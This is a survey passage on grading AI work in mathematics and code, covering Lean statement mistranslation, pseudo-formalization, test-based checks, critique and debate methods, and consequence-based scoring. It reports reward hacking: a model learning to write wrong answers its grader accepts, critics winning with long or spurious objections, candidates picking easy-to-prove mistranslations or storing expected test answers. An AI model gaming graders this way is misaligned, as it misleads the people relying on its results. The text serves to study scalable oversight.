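### Does the formal statement match the problem?

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't establish that the statement is the one somebody had in mind.

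Xena gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural translation into Lean states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistranslation could never lead Lean to accept a bad proof of the theorem, because a false statement has no proof. It could cause trouble if a developer asked the candidate to prove or disprove the statement, because the candidate could disprove it in one line and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof.

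A mistranslation that makes the statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number larger than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody copies the definition of a prime from Lean's home page but reverses one inequality sign, so that n is prime if no k larger than n divides it. No number above 1 has a divisor larger than itself, so every number above 1 counts as prime. The conjecture becomes trivial, since any even number larger than 2 can be split into 2 and the remainder, as in 10 = 2 + 8. The kernel would accept the proof, and the line that states the theorem would look correct.

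A reader could catch this mistake by testing the definition on a few numbers, such as 8, which should not be prime. Checking gets harder as the number of definitions grows. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The startup Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

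Xena treats the proof as by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If a wrong definition left one of the groups off the list, the statement would be false and nobody could have proved it. This argument works well for mistakes that make a theorem false, but not for those that make it easier to prove, like the one in the Goldbach example.

Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

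Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the same problem in the work of the small website behind it. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Grading only the statement

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that researchers who test model graders on ordinary written proofs are measuring the wrong ability. The "spec", or specification, is the exact statement of what has to be true. His argument has four steps:

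1. A proof needs no grader once it is in a formal language.
2. The difficult part of getting it there is translating the statement faithfully. Given the statement, an AI agent can usually manage the proof.
3. The kernel then checks all the reasoning, and its verdict isn't another model's opinion.
4. A grader is needed only to decide whether the formal statement says what people meant.

He criticizes QEDBench in particular for declining to use Lean because of the cost of annotation. He prefers VeriBench, which tests whether an AI agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should. In June 2026, his answer to that question was "mostly no".

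The Goldbach example supports the fourth step. Miranda doesn't discuss another practical advantage, which is that experts have to check a statement only once, however many candidates attempt it, just as they have to write a reference answer only once. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, for example, people review each new problem and a program checks all the solutions.

It matters who writes the statement, though. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it. A candidate that does both could choose a translation that is easy to prove, even without intending to cheat. If it tries twenty translations and one contains a mistake like the reversed sign, that may well be the one it manages to prove. A developer can avoid this by finalizing the statement before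 the candidate starts.

The second step is the most doubtful. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code, although the company had strong reasons to provide it. But the step is becoming easier to defend. Anthropic has produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Taylor writes that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers in Lean.

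Miranda also underestimates how useful graders of written proofs are. A kernel gives no partial credit, so a proof missing one lemma fails just as a page of nonsense does. It also doesn't check attribution or exposition, which First Proof's referees scored separately. One of ProofCouncil's solutions followed Schwartz's paper without citing him, and a kernel would accept a Lean translation of it.

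Even grading whether a formal statement matches its source may not be easy for a model. When both are short, the task resembles comparing an answer with a reference, which models do well on olympiad problems. But when the formal statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, the grader needs to understand an area of research. Jiang, Liang and colleagues think a model trained to score the match could reduce the work of reviewing, but that its score doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing.

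Some Lean experts worry about how fast AI systems now produce formal mathematics. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large coordinated effort but warns that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. For example, if later theorems build on a faulty definition, the kernel will still accept them.

### Between written and formal proofs

Translating a whole proof into Lean is still hard in many areas of research. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead had a model rewrite the candidate's proof in ordinary English, as a series of modules structured like a formal proof. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion, the argument connecting them, and a list of the earlier results it uses.

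The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final step collects the objections and decides which ones matter, because some will be about typos. The user can set how strict this step is.

One example is a flawed solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. It proved early on that a set S can't contain both d and −d, and a later lemma wrongly treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. These two claims were far apart in the original proof. The model caught the mistake in a rewritten version, where the early result appeared next to the argument that misused it.

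Models tend to get less accurate as their input gets longer. The method relies on this, since a module stays about the same length however long the whole proof is.

To test this on research mathematics, the team used the referees' reports from First Proof's June batch. They left out one system whose proofs had very many errors. From the rest, they kept only solutions that every referee had found seriously flawed or essentially flawless. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 known errors. GPT-5.5 looked for the errors, either in the original proof or module by module. It could search the web, but not the First Proof site.

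| | Known errors found | Objections that matched a known error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 54% | 76% |
| Module by module | 66% | 77% |

The difference is about three errors out of 24, so this test alone is weak evidence. Running the module method several times raised the share of errors found to 71%, while repeating the ordinary method barely helped.

GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched them. Its mistakes in doing so would affect both methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages. The referees may also have missed some errors, so a few of the unmatched objections could be right.

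Larger tests gave similar results. The team collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to look for the errors. The module method found more of them and raised fewer other objections, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. On 200 solutions to competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, and the module method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps.

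Splitting up a proof makes premise 2 less of an obstacle, because a grader that can't follow forty pages may be able to follow one. But a language model still checks each module, so a false belief about mathematics can still get through. Rewriting also adds a risk, because a model that tidies up a proof might repair a gap without mentioning it, and the grader would then pass an argument the candidate never made. In some tests, the team had a model compare the original with the rewrite and fix differences, but they acknowledge that a faithful rewrite is hard to produce.

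### Code that supports a proof

Sorani and colleagues collected their proofs from the Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory contest with ten problems about formulas for constants such as π. The organizers had unpublished proofs for eight of them, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone can test such a formula by calculating both sides to a thousand digits. If they match, the formula is very probably true, but a particular proof of it may still be wrong.

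Sorani and colleagues place the available evidence on a "trust spectrum", from weakest to strongest: numerical checks, programs that manipulate formulas exactly, and formal proofs in a language such as Lean. Contestants used all three kinds. Their 228 submissions contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code. One of the open conjectures received a correct formal proof.

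The team's grading procedure runs the contestants' code and searches the Lean files for axioms the contestant added and for "sorry", a command that lets a user leave a gap in a proof. A Lean file containing either can compile without proving the theorem. The table compares the three model graders' verdicts on the code from 120 submissions with the human verdicts.

| Verdicts on code | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
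|---|---|---|
| Same as the human verdict | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| More lenient than the human verdict | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Stricter than the human verdict | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The improvement is real but starts from a low base. Giving every submission the most common human verdict would also have achieved 54.2%. The procedure mainly helped by halving false positives, from 23.6% of all verdicts to 11.7%.

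The model graders still disagreed with the human graders on more than a third of the code, because working out what a program's result proves takes judgment, even though running it is mechanical. A program might run without errors but confirm only three of the five steps in an argument. The human graders counted code as correct only if it reproduced every step a proof would need.

Lean code was easier for people to grade. The expert had to read the definitions and the statement, confirm that the code compiled and look for gaps, so the length of the proof hardly mattered.

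### Software tests

Software developers have long relied on tests, a weaker mechanical check that runs a program on particular inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Writing tests for a program is often much easier than writing the program, and a test doesn't become less accurate when a stronger model writes the code.

For example, Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version of RealWorld, a standard practice project for web developers. RealWorld comes with official tests that send requests to the server and click through the site in a real browser. The developer counts any program that passes these tests as an implementation of RealWorld. He also proved a few properties of his version in Lean, but the tests cover most of what it does.

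Tests can miss faults because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a candidate writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. It would pass a test for every year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong about 2100. A candidate can also pass tests without solving the problem, for instance by storing the expected answers. More tests make both problems less likely but can't rule them out when the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

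A formal proof can show that a program is correct for every input, but writing one used to take an enormous amount of work. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) cites seL4, an operating system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. He expects language models to take over most of this work, because once the statement to be proved is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as one exists.

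The statement can still leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting program return its list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A large program may have hundreds of such requirements, and people often notice a missing one only after something goes wrong.

### Models that set each other tasks

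A person or model can set a task without knowing the answer if a computer can work it out. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a contest built on this idea. Language models take turns writing short programs, and all the models, including the one that wrote the program, try to predict what it will print. The organizers then run the program to get the correct answer.

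One such question is what number results from starting with 7 and repeating two steps fifty times: multiply by 3, then keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. A weak model can write a program for this without being able to follow it through all fifty rounds. It can therefore set a question that separates two much stronger models. Premise 2 is false here, and so is premise 5, because the supply of correct verdicts is practically unlimited.

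Each game has 50 rounds. In each round, a player has up to three attempts to write a question that runs without error, comes with nine wrong options and differs enough from the player's earlier questions. The last rule stops a model from asking about the same trick in every round. The prompt encourages players to write questions that they can answer and their rivals can't.

A player sees the correct answer with three of the wrong options. Because the choice and order of options can affect a model's answer, the organizers repeat each question with different options until they have a stable estimate of how often the player gets it right. They then compare the players in pairs and rank them with TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games.

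Gould and colleagues studied six models and found that weaker models could consistently tell stronger ones apart. In one set of games among four of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always finished first and Claude 3 Haiku always finished last, no matter how much the players knew about earlier rounds. These models are old, but a newer model's answers would be just as easy to check.

The ranking depends on who writes the questions. Gould and colleagues found that models can write questions that suit their own strengths, so a group of closely related models might raise one another's rankings. This form of self-preference remains even when every verdict is correct. The ranking is also only relative, and it measures how well models predict a program's output without running it. Gould and colleagues argue that many kinds of reasoning, including chess and spatial puzzles, fit this format. That may be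 true, but a model could be very good at tracing loops and still write poor proofs.

### Tasks without a specification

Most professional work has no formal specification. Nobody can define in Lean what makes a supermarket chain's plan good, or what it means for a report to emphasize the right risks. Mechanical checks of figures and sources are easy to run and catch real mistakes, but a plan that passes all of them can still bankrupt the company.

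A developer could replace a vague requirement, such as "a clear summary of the main risks", with one that a program can check, such as "under 200 words and mentions all five risks on this list". A candidate can meet the second requirement with a summary that nobody would want to read, and training on that grade doesn't reward a better one. The program also gives no credit for finding an important sixth risk that the experts who wrote the list overlooked.

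## Grading without any known answer

Some tasks have neither a known answer nor a program that can check the work. A developer can still collect indirect evidence about a solution by testing whether it helps solve related problems or whether a hostile critic can find a flaw in it.

### Testing a solution by what it helps to solve

Mathematicians sometimes judge a claim they can't yet prove by what follows from it. For example, they derived many results from the unproven Riemann hypothesis, and the range and coherence of those results counted in its favor. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to grading. Its method, Consequence-Based Utility, shows a model a problem and a candidate solution, then has the model attempt related problems with known answers. A correct solution should help the model solve those related problems.

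The solution's score is the model's success rate on the related problems:

U(C) = (1 / KT) × Σ v(k, t)

Here C is the candidate's solution, K is the number of related problems and T is the number of attempts at each. The sum covers every attempt, and v(k, t) is 1 if attempt t at problem k gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the model attempts two related problems 64 times each and gets 96 attempts right, the solution scores 96/128, or 0.75.

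One of the problems concerns the Coxeter group of type D8, a set of symmetries built up from reflections. The task is to add up a certain collection of elements, square the total and find the sum of the resulting coefficients. The total behaves like the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing and the answer is the number of elements in the collection. This equals the number of "left cells" (the pieces into which the group divides), which is 11,504 for D8.

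A language model's wrong solution starts with the same insight. It then counts 170 irreducible representations of the group, which are the basic ways of writing its symmetries as matrices. A grader could easily miss the error because most of the argument is correct.

One of the related problems is the same question for type E7. A model that follows the correct solution will count the left cells of E7, while one that follows the wrong solution will count the representations of E7 and get the wrong answer. The wrong solution should therefore score lower, even if the model couldn't have spotted the error by reading that solution.

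#### How well it works

Mathematicians wrote 192 research-level problems for the experiment, 70 originals and 122 variants. They designed the variants to be straightforward for anyone who understood the original. For each original, the team collected nine solutions by leading models, four right and five wrong, and people checked both the final answers and the reasoning. An expert also wrote a solution.

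Four open models then scored the solutions both by ordinary grading on a scale from 1 to 10 and by Consequence-Based Utility. They did 64 runs per solution with each method, so neither had an advantage in computation. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. It also gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong solution to the same problem, counting a tie as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%.

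| Model | Top solution correct: ordinary grading | Top solution correct: utility | AUC: ordinary grading | AUC: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss 20b | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

With at most 70 problems, the nine-point gain for gpt-oss 120b amounts to about six problems, which could be luck. But all four models improved on both measures.

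The new method was also much fairer to the experts' solutions, which were often terse. As an ordinary grader, gpt-oss 120b scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems. With the new method, it did so on 83%.

Son and colleagues also compared the scores of right and wrong solutions as the problems got harder for the model. The gap between the scores shrank sharply under ordinary grading but persisted under the new method, even on problems the model almost never solved. This is evidence against premise 2, that grading takes about as much ability as doing the task. To grade a solution, the model only had to use it on an easier problem, without solving the original problem or finding any flaw in the solution.

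#### Objections

The method needs related problems, and Son and colleagues paid experts about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. They acknowledge that getting variants with verified answers can be nearly as hard as getting the original answer. The experts also knew how to solve the original problems when they wrote the variants. For an unsolved problem, nobody can be sure which easier problems depend on the same idea.

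To avoid relying on experts, the team tried related problems that models had written or that were generated automatically from theorems in earlier papers. On graduate-level questions, gpt-oss 20b's top-scoring solution was correct 72% to 79% of the time with the new method and 43% to 45% of the time with ordinary grading. However, the reference answers were ones that three leading models agreed on, and another model decided which solutions were correct, so a mistake shared by these models would distort the results. On easier contest problems, ordinary grading did better (94% compared with 86%), probably because the model could solve the related problems regardless of which solution it had seen.

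A wrong solution may also teach a useful method. Suppose a candidate solution correctly identifies the task as counting the left cells of D8 but gives the wrong number, 11,054. Its method also works for E7, so it will score about as high as a correct solution. Conversely, a correct solution might cite a theorem that applies only to D8, which wouldn't help with E7.

Even with the experts' variants, about a quarter of the top-scoring solutions were wrong, although every problem had several correct solutions. On a frontier task, all the solutions may be wrong, and the method will still rank one of them first. It could help an expert decide which of ten attempts to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the expert's review.

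### Models that attack each other's answers

Marro and colleagues look for flaws directly. Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct unless a critic identifies a specific flaw and a judge confirms it. It relies on confirming a flaw being easier than certifying a whole solution, as with the false lemma on page 23 of a long proof. The procedure has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
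2. The model that will answer the question can first object that it is badly posed or that the author's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped from the test.
3. The second model answers the question.
4. The author either accepts this answer or names a flaw in it.
5. If the author names a flaw, the two models debate it for up to five turns each.
6. The models not involved in the dispute vote on whether the flaw is real. If they disagree, a person decides.

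Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer one another's. This produced 1,897 attempts at valid questions. The model that wrote the question accepted the answer in 1,201 of these attempts and challenged it in 618. In the rest, the answering model gave no answer. Models acting as judges upheld 566 of the challenges and left 44 for people to decide.

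One answer gave the correct formula for a measure of an operator's size but called it by the name of a different measure. The author pointed this out, and the model that wrote the answer conceded. GPT-3.5 nevertheless voted against the objection, while explaining that it was valid. A person can correct a mistake like this fairly quickly. Including early trials, people ruled on 186 disputes in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each.

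The resulting ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their rankings in three mathematics contests. This was a fairly easy test, because four of the models scored above 80% in every contest and the other four scored below 30%. The ranking also barely changed when weak models replaced people as the final judges, which is unsurprising because people had decided only about 2% of the valid attempts.

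### Critiques as an aid to a weaker grader

Under Marro and colleagues' rules, an objection has to identify the actual flaw in an answer. If the answer is wrong for a different reason than the objection gives, the judge rejects the objection and the wrong answer passes.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well models diagnose errors. They collected solutions in medicine, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, and had experts mark or check the errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at recognizing that a solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the error. People also found this difficult. On a set of hard medical questions, a single clinician correctly judged 58% of the solutions and identified the marked error in only 34% of the flawed ones.

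#### When critiques help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports some of the best results for a grader weaker than the candidate. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a copy of it, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the strong model defended without a critic.

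The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for recognizing right answers and wrong ones.

| Candidate and critic | Judge | Tasks the candidate solved | Tasks the judge could solve | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
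| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 74% | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss 120b | gpt-oss 20b | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points (within the margin of error) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points (within the margin of error) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. When gpt-oss 20b reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time, compared with 16% to 31% with a critic. Because the unsuccessful pairs fell short in both respects, five pairs aren't enough to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more.

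Where critiques helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Critiques can apparently raise a weak judge to about the critic's level, but not much above it. Adding rebuttals barely changed the verdicts, so a developer can get most of the benefit from a single critique.

The critics were also quite good at judging answers from copies of themselves, and were right 76% to 91% of the time. Only about 60% to 74% of the answers were correct, so a critic that approved everything would have been right only that often. These critics must therefore have caught some of the errors. But a critic can test a program on an example input, or a rule for a puzzle on the examples provided, and many frontier tasks don't allow such checks.

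#### When debate doesn't help

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results on factual questions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

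People picked the true statement 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% of the time afterwards, a clear improvement. But with roughly 100 people in each condition, 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. When a single model argued for one side and answered questions, people's accuracy didn't improve.

The judges' confidence was somewhat useful. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after reading it were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a developer who relied on them would need another way to grade the rest.

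Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the team didn't instruct the judges to hold a particular view, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude's drop was within the margin of error.

The format probably explains part of the difference from Elasky and colleagues' results. Their critic could agree with a correct answer, while one of Carro and colleagues' debaters always had to defend a falsehood. A judge can also check an alleged error in a program by reasoning through the code, which it can't do for an obscure historical fact.

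A critique of the supermarket's plan could contain both kinds of claim, some about its arithmetic and some about how customers will react. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can break open-ended work into claims that are easier to check, but they haven't tested this.

#### Critics during training

Grading is harder when the model being graded is trained on the grader's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model was trained on school mathematics with a copy of itself as the grader and no reference answers. The share of answers the grader passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the grader would accept.

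*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on contest-style mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model as the grader. Without a critic, the model's grades kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Adding a critic kept the grader's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the team trained it with the correct answers.

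The critic was also training to win, and in early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections, which the grader tended to believe. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though this also left less room for complicated but valid objections. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the candidate became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

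### When no critic finds the flaw

An answer with a flaw that no critic finds counts as correct. In Marro and colleagues' experiment, nobody checked the 1,201 answers accepted by the models that wrote the questions. Each of these models had a reason to look for mistakes, because it won if a judge confirmed one, but it would probably accept an answer that shared its own misconception. People can catch false accusations in the disputes that reach them, but not flaws that nobody alleged.

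Missed flaws can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two candidates each answer 100 questions, and the critics never get a correct answer rejected. The first candidate gets 70 right, and the critics find flaws in 24 of its 30 wrong answers, so 76 answers pass. The second gets 60 right, but its mistakes are subtler, and the critics find flaws in just 10 of its 40 wrong answers. 90 of its answers pass, which puts the worse candidate 14 points ahead.

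This worry is realistic for stronger candidates. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, though they also become better critics. Adding more critics will help only if they notice different flaws.

A candidate might also escape criticism by being hard to follow. Marro and colleagues therefore let a critic object that an answer leaves out too much to be checked. If the judges agree, the answer fails even if nobody has found an error. First Proof's referees put the same burden on authors when they rejected proofs with unjustified steps.

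A developer could estimate how many flaws the critics miss by having experts read a random sample of each candidate's accepted answers. But the experts would have to read whole solutions again, which is the work the critics were supposed to save them.
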